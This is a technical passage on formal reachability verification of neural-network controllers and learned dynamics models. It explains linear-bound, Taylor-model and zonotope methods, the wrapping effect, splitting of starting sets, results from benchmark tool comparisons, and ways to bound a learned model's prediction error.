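If x is the output of an earlier ReLU layer, the verifier repeats the step with ΛSW in place of Λ. Affine layers are exact because each one is a matrix product. Once the coefficients apply to the network's input, they form a final row Λ′, and the upper bound's largest value over a box with centre c and half-widths r is its value at c plus |Λ′|r. The lower bound uses the opposite choice of lines.

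For an unstable neuron, the upper line is s(v + p), as before. The lower line can be kv for any slope k between 0 and 1. A common rule sets k = 1 if q is at least as large as p, and k = 0 otherwise, but no fixed rule is always best. For relu(z) − z, a slope of 1 gives the exact lower limit of 0, while a slope of 0 gives −2. For relu(x) − relu(−x) with x between −1 and 1, a slope of 0 gives the exact range, while a slope of 1 gives −2 to 2. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the descent can stop at any time.

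The verifier needs p and q for every neuron before it can draw the lines, so it usually runs a backward pass from each layer in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, as it does for zonotopes, but almost all of it is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

Discarding the linear functions too early can loosen the bounds, because they describe how each output depends on the input. Suppose that in the earlier system, whose next state is 1.1x + 0.2u, x lies between −1 and 1 and CROWN shows that a neural controller's action u stays within 0.1 of −3x. If the verifier keeps only the range of u, which is −3.1 to 3.1, it bounds the next state between −1.72 and 1.72. If it substitutes the linear bounds instead, the next state stays within 0.02 of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.52 and 0.52. Everett and colleagues use this substitution for linear systems with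 neural controllers. For each face of the next set, the signs in the system's input matrix determine whether the upper or the lower bound on each action applies. With a learned dynamics model, the verifier can get the same benefit from one backward pass through the combined network f̂(x, π(x)).

### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial P in the starting state x₀ and an interval I, such that the quantity it describes lies in P(x₀) + I for every x₀ in X₀. An affine layer turns P into WP + b and multiplies the half-widths of I by |W|, as it does for a box.

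The tool POLAR-Express (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) encloses a ReLU using a Bernstein polynomial. The polynomial of order k is a weighted average of the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points, with weights that depend on the input. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial B never falls below it, and for an unstable neuron the gap between them is largest at zero. ReLU(v) therefore lies between B(v) − B(0) and B(v).

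At order 1, B is a straight line and the enclosure is the same as the zonotope's. At order 2, for z between −1 and 2, B equals t + t² with t = (z + 1)/3, and B(0) is 4/9. Subtracting z from B leaves (1 − t)², which lies between 0 and 1, so the computed range of y is −4/9 to 1. The lower limit improves from −0.67 at order 1 to −0.44.

For smooth activations, POLAR-Express tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that gives the smaller interval when combined with the neuron's input. It compares them after this step because a steep polynomial can amplify the error already in I, even if it fits the activation closely.

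The polynomial part keeps nonlinear dependence on the starting state x₀, but everything in the interval I loses its connection to x₀. To slow this loss, POLAR-Express stores some intervals with the matrices that later layers apply to them and evaluates the product only when a numerical bound is required. This limits the wrapping effect, which is the growth caused by repeatedly enclosing sets in boxes.

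The number of polynomial coefficients largely determines how much computation the verifier needs. A polynomial of order 3 in 12 variables has up to 455 coefficients, and one of order 5 has up to 6,188. The verifier needs such a polynomial for every neuron.

### Semidefinite relaxations

The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h(h − v) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly, because the product is zero only if h equals 0 or v. However, the products of unknowns make these conditions difficult to handle. A semidefinite relaxation treats each product of two variables as a new unknown and stores these unknowns in a matrix. The ReLU conditions and the equations of affine layers are then linear in the matrix entries.

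If the entries come from a single actual state, the matrix is a vector times its transpose. Optimising under that constraint is hard, so the relaxation only requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. A solver then maximises or minimises the output. For relu(z) − z, with the input range written as (z + 1)(2 − z) ≥ 0, the output range is again exactly 0 to 1.

A semidefinite relaxation represents dependence between pairs of neurons, which triangle and linear bounds on individual neurons leave out. But a network with 1,000 neurons has about half a million distinct products of two neurons' values, and solving time rises steeply with the number of products. Everett and colleagues compared linear bounds with Reach-SDP, a semidefinite method for closed loops. On the same starting set, the linear bounds were looser but so much faster that the researchers could divide the set into pieces.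 The excess size of the computed sets was then a fifth of Reach-SDP's, and the computation took 1/150 of the time.

### Joining a network to known equations of motion

If the system has known continuous-time equations and a neural controller, the verifier alternates between the two. At each control update, it propagates the current set of states through the network to bound the action. It then holds the action constant and uses the equations to compute every state the system can reach before the next update.

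A Taylor-model step can cover this interval. Suppose dx/dt = −x, x₀ lies between 0 and 1, and the next update is 0.1 s away. The true solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

The verifier guesses that the solution stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2) and substitutes this guess into the right-hand side. The result is the same polynomial with an error of at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.00019. Since this is smaller than the guessed error, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies within the guessed bounds. If the check fails, the verifier widens the interval or shortens the step. With a controller in the loop, the integral also includes the bounds on u.

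The step covers all times between updates, but a learned map f̂ predicts only the state at the end of each step, so a proof about f̂ does not rule out a brief collision in between.

The table shows how six tools combine these methods. The first four took part in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, and the entries for NNV and POLAR-Express follow the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues.

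| Tool | Neural network | Known equations of motion |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models with interval arithmetic |
| NNV | star sets | linear discrete-time equations, or CORA for continuous time |
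| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | Taylor models |

Tools differ in how much dependency information they keep when passing sets between the network and the equations. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models in the same variables throughout, and CROWN-Reach inserts its linear bounds into the Taylor model symbolically. JuliaReach has to convert between zonotopes and Taylor models, which can enlarge the set. Wang and colleagues warn that errors can build up quickly in tools that mainly track the range of reachable states, especially with nonlinear equations or large starting sets.

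immrax turns the equations for n variables into equations for their 2n lower and upper limits, so one simulated trajectory of the larger system describes a box that moves and changes size. The upper limit of a variable, for instance, rises at least as fast as any state on that side of the box could move. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes such a method, with CROWN bounding the controller's action over the box.

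immrax also assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed updates. In the 2026 comparison, it refuted the single-pendulum claim that the other three tools proved. The results do not contradict each other, because a controller that reacts continuously gives a different closed loop from one that holds each action for 0.05 s.

The controllers in that comparison have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation.

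### Neural ordinary differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a dynamics model of the form dx/dt = g(x), where g is a network. Its reachable sets can cover all times between control updates. In principle, any method for nonlinear equations applies, but g is a far longer formula than the equations that describe a typical machine.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built NNVODE, an extension of NNV, for models that mix neural ODEs with ordinary layers. It uses zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear neural ODEs and star sets for linear ones. They tested it on a controlled cart-pole whose starting state was uncertain by only 0.0001. NNVODE took 835 seconds to compute the reachable sets for the first 2 seconds of motion, and JuliaReach took 36. Flow*, the Taylor-model library that CROWN-Reach uses for equations of motion, did not finish the analysis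 of any nonlinear neural ODE within two hours. The researchers tried only three to five settings for each tool, so an expert might get better results.

Running time rose sharply with the number of state variables. NNVODE's fastest zonotope method took 34 seconds on a damped oscillator, 146 seconds with one extra variable added to the model, and 441 seconds with two. The three more elaborate methods all timed out with two extra variables.

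The same researchers replaced the known equations of an adaptive cruise control system with neural ODEs trained on simulation data, and kept the neural controller. Proving that the car keeps a safe distance took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 999 seconds with a nonlinear one. All three systems were safe and had similar reachable sets. This agreement suggests the learned models are good, but none of the proofs bounds ε.

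A proof about a neural ODE can cover either its exact solution or the predictions that software computes with a numerical solver, which takes finite steps. Xie and Alanwar treat the solver's formula as the system to analyse, and note that a claim about the exact solution also requires a bound on the solver's error at each step. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) handles solvers that choose their own step size. Different starting states can lead to different step sizes, so its method, GAINS, builds a graph of all the sequences of steps the solver might take and propagates intervals or linear bounds through it. GAINS keeps the graph small by allowing the solver to change its step size only by fixed factors.

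Some methods guarantee only with a chosen probability that they enclose the reachable states. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) does this with ellipsoids found by random search. GoTube, a later tool based on this method, took 3,066 seconds on the 2-second cart-pole problem, and its sets were usually the largest of those Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared.

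In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a ReLU network to approximate known nonlinear equations. They then certify a bound on the network's error and add a disturbance of up to that size to the neural ODE, so that a safety proof for the network also holds for the original equations. The network is affine within each region where the same neurons are active, so an existing tool for systems that switch between affine laws can analyse it. Certifying the error bound requires comparing the network with the original equations, which are not available for a model trained on measurements.

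### Backward reachability

In backward reachability, the verifier starts from a target set and looks for the states that lead to it. It cannot simply run a ReLU network in reverse, because a ReLU maps every negative input to zero. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore computes a set of pairs, each made up of a state in a chosen region and the state it leads to after a given number of steps. The pairs that end in the target identify its predecessors. If the target is the unsafe set U, the verifier needs an over-approximation of the predecessors, and the system is safe if this over-approximation does not overlap X₀. If the target is a goal, the verifier must include only states that are guaranteed to reach it. Everett and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds such states.

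### Rounding errors

The methods above are sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can make them unsound on a computer. For example, the network relu(x + 10⁹) − 10⁹ equals x in exact arithmetic for x between 0 and 30. In single precision, numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart, so x + 10⁹ rounds to 10⁹ and the output is always 0. A verifier that uses single precision therefore finds that the only possible output is 0, even though the same network can output 30 in double precision.

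Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller. When a neuron adds up 1,000 products in single precision, the error is at most about 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values. But later layers can amplify this error, and a proof may depend on a very small margin. Outward rounding, as in interval arithmetic, keeps the bounds sound. Where the hardware only rounds to the nearest number, the verifier can instead widen each neuron's range by the worst possible error. The wider range also covers rounding in the deployed network if its arithmetic is at least as precise.

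Star sets and semidefinite relaxations also rely on numerical solvers that stop when their answer is close enough, so a reported maximum may be slightly below the true one. A careful verifier uses the solver's output only as a guide for computing a bound that holds despite rounding errors. Random tests are unlikely to reveal such errors. Xie and Alanwar checked their computed sets against many simulated trajectories and found no violations. This is good evidence against a serious mistake, but a set too small by one part in a billion would probably pass the same test.

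## Why computed reachable sets widen over many steps, and how to limit it

To cover a whole rollout, a verifier applies the one-step bounds from the previous section repeatedly, starting each later step from the set it computed for the step before. That set contains some states that the system cannot reach. The verifier propagates these along with the reachable states and adds more at every step, so the computed set can grow without limit even when the true set stays the same size.

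### Growth that the system does not have

Suppose a map rotates every state of a two-variable system by 45 degrees around the origin. Rotation preserves distances, so the true set never grows. Both variables start between −0.1 and 0.1, and the verifier encloses the set in an upright box after each step. After the first step, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The next step rotates this whole box, including its four unreachable corners, and the new box has a half-width of 0.2. Every step multiplies the half-width by √2, so it reaches 3.2 after 10 steps and about 102 after 20. The true set after 10 or 20 steps is the original square, because it has rotated through a multiple of 90 degrees.

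This false growth, called the wrapping effect, can hide the fact that a system is stable. If the same map also multiplies every distance by 0.8, the true set has a half-width of about 0.001 after 20 steps. The boxes still grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 per step and reach a half-width of 1.2.

Any oscillating system rotates its states this way in the plane of position and velocity. The amount of wrapping depends on how often the verifier computes a new box. One full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees multiplies the box's half-width by 16. With 36 steps of 10 degrees the factor is 199, and with 360 steps of 1 degree it is 480. Shortening the time step makes the wrapping worse, up to a limiting factor of e^{2π}, or about 535, per turn.

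An engineer can distinguish wrapping from true stretching by running many sampled trajectories and comparing their spread with the computed sets. If the samples spread nearly as fast as the computed sets, the map does stretch differences, and a tighter method will gain little. If the computed sets grow much faster, most of the excess is probably an artefact. For a linear map with matrix A, both growth rates can be calculated without samples. In the long run, the true set grows at a rate given by the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value, and the boxes grow at a rate given by the largest eigenvalue of |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries. For the 45-degree turn, these rates are 1 and √2.

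### Runaway growth in nonlinear maps

In a nonlinear map, a wider set also makes the next enclosure looser. The gap between a smooth curve and the straight lines that enclose it grows roughly with the square of the range they cover. Suppose a system shrinks differences by a tenth at each step, and the enclosure adds half the square of the current half-width r. The next half-width is then

0.9r + 0.5r².

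When the half-width r is below 0.2, the shrinking outweighs the added error, and a computed set that starts at r = 0.1 is down to 0.053 after ten steps. Above 0.2, the added error is larger, so the computed set grows even though the true set still shrinks. A computed set that starts at r = 0.4 passes 1 at step 6, reaches 22 at step 10 and 260 at step 11, and by step 16 exceeds the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can store.

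A computed set can therefore look reasonable for many steps and then become infinite within a few more. For the same reason, modestly shrinking the starting set can make a failed proof succeed.

### Carrying linear dependence from step to step

A zonotope avoids the wrapping in the example because the turn multiplies its generators by a matrix, which is exact. At each step, the verifier computes a box around the zonotope only to check safety, then discards the box and continues from the zonotope. The box's half-width never exceeds 0.141.

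Errors added during the steps are harder to handle. Suppose each step of the turning map adds an error of up to 0.001 to each variable, for instance from a neuron's enclosure. If the verifier collects these errors in a single interval for each variable and encloses the result in a box after every turn, they amount to 2.47 after 20 steps, compared with 0.024 if it stores each step's error separately and turns it exactly. But the list of stored errors grows at every step, so a tool eventually has to merge some of them into a simpler shape, which brings back some wrapping. DiffReach, the tool used in Shen and Chou's planner, keeps only a short list of such terms when it analyses known equations of motion.

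Another remedy is to enclose the set in a shape that fits it better. In this example, an octagon with faces parallel and diagonal to the axes stops the wrapping because it can enclose both the upright and the turned square exactly. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) develops shapes of this kind that adapt to the system. Each extra face adds computation because the verifier has to solve a separate bounding problem for it, and good directions for the faces are hard to find when there are many state variables.

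DiffReach preserves linear dependence across both networks and equations of motion. It describes the state as

x = c + Az + I,

where z stands for the starting variables and time, A is a matrix and I is an interval for each state variable. This is a Taylor model with a linear polynomial. It is also the region between two parallel linear bounds, so CROWN can produce it directly if its upper and lower bounds have the same slopes. DiffReach imposes this condition on every network it analyses. The network's output then has the same form as its input, and the tool never has to convert between two kinds of set.

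At each step, DiffReach applies CROWN to the network f̂(c + Az + r), treating z and r as inputs, with r ranging over I. The output keeps its linear dependence on z, while the effect of r becomes part of a new interval. Describing each set takes about n² numbers for n state variables, however long the rollout, so a GPU can process many sets at once. But parallel lines fit a ReLU less closely than lines with separate slopes, as the previous section showed.

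Shen and Chou contrast this with earlier tools, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, which they say typically turn Taylor models into intervals before analysing the network. This may overstate how much dependence CROWN-Reach loses, because its symbolic link between linear bounds and Taylor models restores at least part of it.

### Verifying several steps at once

Recursive analysis bounds one step, encloses the result in a simple shape and uses that shape as the input for the next step. One-shot analysis treats t steps of the model as a single network t times as deep and bounds its output directly from the starting set. It does not enclose the intermediate states in simple shapes, so it avoids the wrapping effect.

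*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proves that one-shot analysis is at least as tight as recursive analysis for a large class of verifiers. These verifiers replace each operation in the network with constraints on its inputs and output, then look for the largest and smallest outputs that satisfy all the constraints. The class includes exact search, linear programs that use the ReLU triangle, and CROWN's backward pass. In recursive analysis, the state at step 1 can be any point in the enclosing shape, even if no starting state leads there. Recursive analysis therefore allows every combination of values that one-shot analysis allows, and usually more, so its largest output is at least as large.

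The theorem does not cover forward linear bounds, which a verifier computes from the input towards the output. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample using a network trained to imitate a two-variable oscillator. The one-shot boxes were tighter than the recursive ones with backward bounds but looser with forward bounds.

The proof also assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each neuron. In practice, recursive analysis has wider neuron ranges. For triangles, this only adds to the advantage of one-shot analysis, because the triangle for a wide range contains the triangle for a narrower one. But a CROWN verifier that chooses each lower line from the neuron's range may choose different lines in the two analyses, so the proof doesn't directly apply.

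Chen and colleagues tested the method on a learned dynamics model. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to predict the next state of a simulated cart-pole under a fixed controller, with a time step of 0.05 s. The starting set was 0.2 m wide in the cart's position and 0.07 radians wide in the pole's angle. One-shot analysis with linear programs gave informative bounds for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, while the recursive bounds became too loose within 8 steps. One-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds to compute 8 steps, about 52 times as long as the 3.1 seconds for recursive analysis. The bounds apply to the network but not necessarily to the simulated cart-pole, because the analysis does not bound the network's one-step error ε.

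A second model of the same cart-pole was much harder to verify. It combined a linear approximation with a small network for the remaining dynamics, had a separate neural controller, and allowed a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each state variable at every step. The researchers used backward linear bounds, which are looser than linear programs but can handle the model's tanh neurons. One-shot analysis was again tighter than step-by-step analysis, but both were too loose to be useful after 3 steps. The two tests differ in the model, the disturbance and the verifier, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

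One-shot analysis removes the error from enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape between steps, but the error from bounding each neuron still accumulates as the network gets deeper. One-shot analysis also takes about N times as much computation as recursive analysis to cover N steps, because CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

Chen and colleagues recommend analysing as many steps at once as time and memory allow. A verifier can draw a box after each block of steps and start the next block from that box. For the 45-degree turn, drawing a box after every fifth step gives a half-width of 0.4 after 20 steps, compared with 102 when a box is drawn after every step. The verifier must still compute a set for each step within a block to check the safety claim, but it does not use those sets as inputs.

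Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly across time steps, using a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and a horizon of 10 steps. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. The network had random weights and did not model a real system, so the comparison is a better guide to speed than to the tightness to expect from a trained model.

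### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also divide the starting set into pieces, propagate each piece separately and check that none of the resulting sets overlaps the unsafe set. The pieces cover every starting state, so the proof still holds for all of X₀. Everett and colleagues note that a large starting set loosens the bounds on the network. In a smaller piece, more ReLU neurons have inputs that stay on one side of zero, so they need no enclosure, and the lines bounding smooth activations are closer together.

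Splitting works best against runaway growth. In the earlier nonlinear example, a set with a half-width of 0.4 grows without bound, but four pieces with a half-width of 0.1 all shrink. Splitting helps much less against pure wrapping, which enlarges small and large boxes by the same factor. Keeping the boxes of the 45-degree turn close to their true size for 20 steps would require dividing each side of the square into about 1,000 parts, or a million pieces in total, while a single zonotope gives the exact set.

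The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Dividing each of 12 variables into two parts makes 4,096 pieces, and dividing each into eight makes about 69 billion, so an engineer has to decide which variables matter most. Uniform splitting wastes time on pieces that were already safe. Recursive splitting starts with the whole set and divides only the pieces for which the proof fails, which concentrates the work where the margin is small.

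Computing the network's bounds usually takes longer than following the equations of motion, and the two computations don't need equally fine divisions. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use coarse pieces for the network and divide each one further for the equations.

Jafarpour and colleagues also tighten the boxes without splitting them. The upper face of a box can move outwards only as fast as the states on that face, so the controller's output elsewhere in the box has no effect on it. Running CROWN separately for each face would use this fully but requires one run per state variable at every step. As a compromise, they run CROWN once for the whole box and then evaluate the resulting linear bounds on each face. For controllers with ReLU neurons, they prove that the compromise gives boxes at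 least as tight as a single bound for the whole box does, and that separate runs give boxes at least as tight as the compromise.

On a graphics processor, splitting takes little extra time because the pieces run in parallel. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, dividing the starting set into 8 pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.94 to 27.56, while the running time rose from 0.0021 to 0.0048 seconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.18, but took 0.1084 seconds. Shen and Chou do not name the system used in this test, so the volumes are hard to interpret. Volume is the product of the widths of all the variables, so a 70% reduction would mean sets a third narrower in each direction for a system with 3 variables, but only a tenth narrower for one with 12.

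### DiffReach over long horizons

Shen and Chou also tested how the sets grow over horizons up to five times as long as in their other quadrotor experiments. They divided the volume of each computed set by the volume they found with dense sampling, and took the median over all trajectories with finite sets.

| Quadrotor model | Original horizon | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planning model, no splitting | 1.32 | 1.89 |
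| Known equations with neural controller, no splitting | 1.86 | 18.6 |
| Known equations with neural controller, 8 pieces | 1.92 | 6.24 |

The medians include only trajectories with finite reachable sets, so they leave out the worst failures. Without splitting, 42% of the trajectories in the test with known equations had infinite reachable sets. Splitting the starting range of the quadrotor's three tilt and heading angles lowered this share to 24%. At twice the original horizon, the median was higher with splitting (2.98) than without it (2.16). Shen and Chou warn that the medians may not reflect the improvement because of this exclusion.

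The two systems in the table are very different, so their results don't show that learned dynamics are easier to analyse than known equations. The learned planning model has only the quadrotor's position as its state and a velocity command as its action. The known equations have 12 state variables, including the angles and rotation rates, in continuous time. If the volumes cover all the variables of each system, the ratio of 18.6 for the known equations means that the sets are about 28% too wide in each of 12 directions, and the ratio of 1.89 for the learned model means that they are about 24% too wide in each of 3. On that assumption, the finite sets are about equally loose, and the systems differ mainly in how many sets become infinite.

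The pushing task is the other experiment with a trained dynamics model. Its state is the position and angle of the T-shaped object and the position of the pusher. Shen and Chou used data from a physics simulator to train one network that predicts the next state for planning, and a neural ODE for training and analysing the low-level controller. The comparison with immrax uses the known quadrotor equations. immrax ran slightly faster than DiffReach there, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95% of them became infinite.

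A larger test models six quadrotors pulled towards the centre of the group by a spring-like force, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps of 0.02 s, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones in the position variables. The analysis took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The ten-joint arm from the first section has only 40 state variables, but its sets were looser and splitting was more important, so tightness over many steps does not depend only on the number of variables.

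### What four tools could prove in 2026

The annual tool comparison by Sasaki and colleagues tests current tools on a fixed set of 12 benchmarks. All 12 use known equations and only the controllers are learned, so the results do not show how well a tool would handle a learned dynamics model. The table gives the time each claim covers and how often the controller chooses a new action in that time.

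| Benchmark | Time | Control updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 5 s or 20 s | 10 or 20 | proved by three or four tools |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 50 | proved by three tools |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 s | 10 | proved for some starting speeds, refuted for others |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 | proved by three tools, refuted by immrax |
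| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | 20 | proved by two tools, unknown for CORA |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 0.4 s | 20 | refuted by three tools |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | refuted by three tools |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | proved by two tools, unknown for JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |
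| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 30 | proved by all four tools |
| Navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 30 | proved by two tools |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | proved by CORA for a smaller starting set |

For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text, so it is not counted here.

No tool proved a claim for the full starting set over more than 50 control updates. The lists of results omit many problems that a tool did not solve or did not attempt, so the count of unknown results, 5 of 68, understates the difficulty. JuliaReach, for instance, could not verify the standard navigation controller, and its list omits that case.

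Several of the proofs required splitting the starting set into many pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds, while CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA's analysis of the double pendulum was inconclusive, but CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach with 72 pieces in 825 seconds.

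In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this limit, the only nonlinear safety condition in the competition, but they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", which would prevent a proof of a linear condition too. The true dynamics cannot easily account for this growth. Without thrust, the uncertainty in the starting velocity would widen the range of positions along each axis from 36 m to about 58 m in 40 seconds, and the simulated runs with the controller look stable. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays below the speed limit after halving the range of starting velocities. This suggests that the wide starting set causes much of the problem, as in the example of runaway growth.

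For the cart-pole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control updates cause the widening. The tool must pass a set from the equations to the controller and back 500 times, and it can lose some dependence each time. CROWN-Reach lists an unknown result for its "Balancing" benchmark, which is apparently the cart-pole. CORA succeeded only with the reduced starting set described in the first section.

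The tools are getting faster, but they are not proving much more. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of them returned in 2026, and the cases they proved, refuted or left unknown were essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in JuliaReach, whose time for the less robust double-pendulum controller fell from 40 minutes to 14.

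### Training networks that are easier to verify

The remedies so far assume a fixed network. An engineer who can still choose or retrain the network has more options, such as making it smaller. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that reachable sets are easier to compute for networks with fewer layers and neurons.

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training for the robust controller represented the uncertainty in each state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set instead of a single point. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds, but took 412 seconds and required recursive splitting for the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed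 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust controller, and 640 pieces and 135 seconds for the standard one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller. The robust controller was easier to verify with all four tools, though the benchmark contains only one controller of each kind.

Robust training does not guarantee that a controller meets its specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification, and CROWN-Reach found a violation starting from a corner of the initial set. The benchmark's two controllers have different safety limits, so their results do not show which is safer.

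DiffReach can apply the same idea to dynamics models, because it can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the computed sets. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual multi-step prediction loss. For each training example, the tool computes the reachable sets from a small box around the recorded starting state and adds up their widths over all steps and state variables. If this sum is V, the loss is

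prediction error + weight × average of log(1 + V).

The logarithm keeps a few enormous sets from dominating training. Early in training, the sets can still be large enough to make the weight updates unstable. Shen and Chou therefore begin with one-step predictions and gradually extend the horizon while shrinking the starting boxes to the target size.

They compared models and controllers trained with and without the penalty on 1,000 random starting sets and test trajectories. The penalty made the computed sets much smaller and reduced prediction and tracking accuracy only slightly. Under large disturbances, a planner that used the penalised networks and avoided large or unsafe reachable sets succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with ordinary networks, especially on the quadrotor. Under small disturbances, the two did about equally well. The trial on a real robot arm was only a demonstration,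 without measured success rates.

For a dynamics model, the penalty carries the risk described earlier for contractive models. Training can reduce V by tightening the network's enclosures, for instance by keeping more neurons on one side of zero, which is harmless if the predictions stay accurate. But it can also reduce V by making f̂ stretch differences less than the real system does, which increases ε.

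Shen and Chou partly checked for excessive contraction in their experiments. They ran 64 sampled states from each starting set through the true dynamics and measured the volume of the box around the results. A computed set smaller than this box would have shown that the model contracts too much. The sets from penalised training stayed much closer to the sampled volumes than the sets from ordinary training. With only 64 samples per set, however, the check could miss rare states where the model's error is large.

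## Bounding the model's error and adding it to the reachable set

The reachable sets in the last two sections describe the learned map f̂. To cover the real system as well, a verifier has to widen them by the one-step model error ε, a step that Shen and Chou suggest but do not carry out. Unlike L, ε depends on the true map f, which an engineer can observe only at states where the machine has run. Every bound on ε therefore combines measurements with an assumption about how f behaves elsewhere.

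### Why test error is not ε

Engineers usually judge a model by its error on held-out test data. The largest of these errors is a lower bound on ε, because the model may be worse at an untested state. Suppose an engineer tests 10,000 randomly drawn states and finds no error above 0.001. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that a new state drawn the same way has an error above 0.001 is at most 0.03%, but the test puts no limit on how large that error can be.

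Trajectories may also visit the bad states far more often than random samples do. For example, the states in which a pusher first touches an object may fill a tiny part of the state space, but every push passes through them.

Test data from the same runs as the training data is even weaker evidence. At 50 samples a second, consecutive states are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training states into the test set. Splitting the data by whole runs avoids this.

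### Extending measured errors to a whole region

A Lipschitz constant can turn errors at sampled points into a bound for every point between them. Let x stand for the state and action together, and let rᵢ be the measured error ‖f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)‖ at sample xᵢ. Going from f(x) to f̂(x) by way of f(xᵢ) and f̂(xᵢ) gives

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ rᵢ + (L_f + L_f̂) · ‖x − xᵢ‖,

where L_f and L_f̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model. The bound is tightest for the nearest sample if all the measured errors are equal. Its largest value over the region is a valid ε.

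This bound requires a great many samples. Suppose the two constants add up to 3, the region is a cube with sides of length 1, and the engineer allows 0.01 on top of the measured errors. Every point must then lie within 0.01/3, or 1/300, of a sample. In the maximum norm, a sample at the centre of each grid cell achieves this if the cells are 1/150 wide, so the grid needs 150 cells per dimension. That makes 22,500 samples in two dimensions and about 5 × 10⁸ in four. At 50 samples a second, recording them would take seven and a half minutes in two dimensions and 117 days in four. The cart-pole has five dimensions (four state variables and one action), so it would take 48 years. In practice, recording would take even longer because a machine cannot jump from one grid point to the next.

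Sensor noise increases the bound further. If each recorded state may be off by up to ν, the bound grows by (1 + L_f)ν.

The sum of the constants is often larger than necessary, since the bound only needs the Lipschitz constant of the difference f − f̂. If the real map is 1.1x and the model is 1.11x, the constants add up to 2.21, but the maps differ by only 0.01x, which has a constant of 0.01. Known parts of f can be built into the model so that they cancel in the difference. The simplest is the current state: if both maps have the form x plus a change, only the constants of the two changes count. For the falling pole, each map has a constant of about 1.61 and each change has one of 0.61, so the sum falls from 3.22 to 1.22. This cuts the number of samples needed in two dimensions to about a seventh.

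### Where a limit on the real system's Lipschitz constant could come from

The methods for bounding L_f̂ use the network's weights, so they don't apply to f, which has no weights. Measurements cannot give an upper bound on L_f either. The steepest slope between two recorded points is only a lower bound, because f may be steeper somewhere in between. A common remedy is to multiply the steepest measured slope by a safety factor. New data can show that the factor is too small, if the slope between two points exceeds the assumed bound, but no measurement can show that it is large enough.

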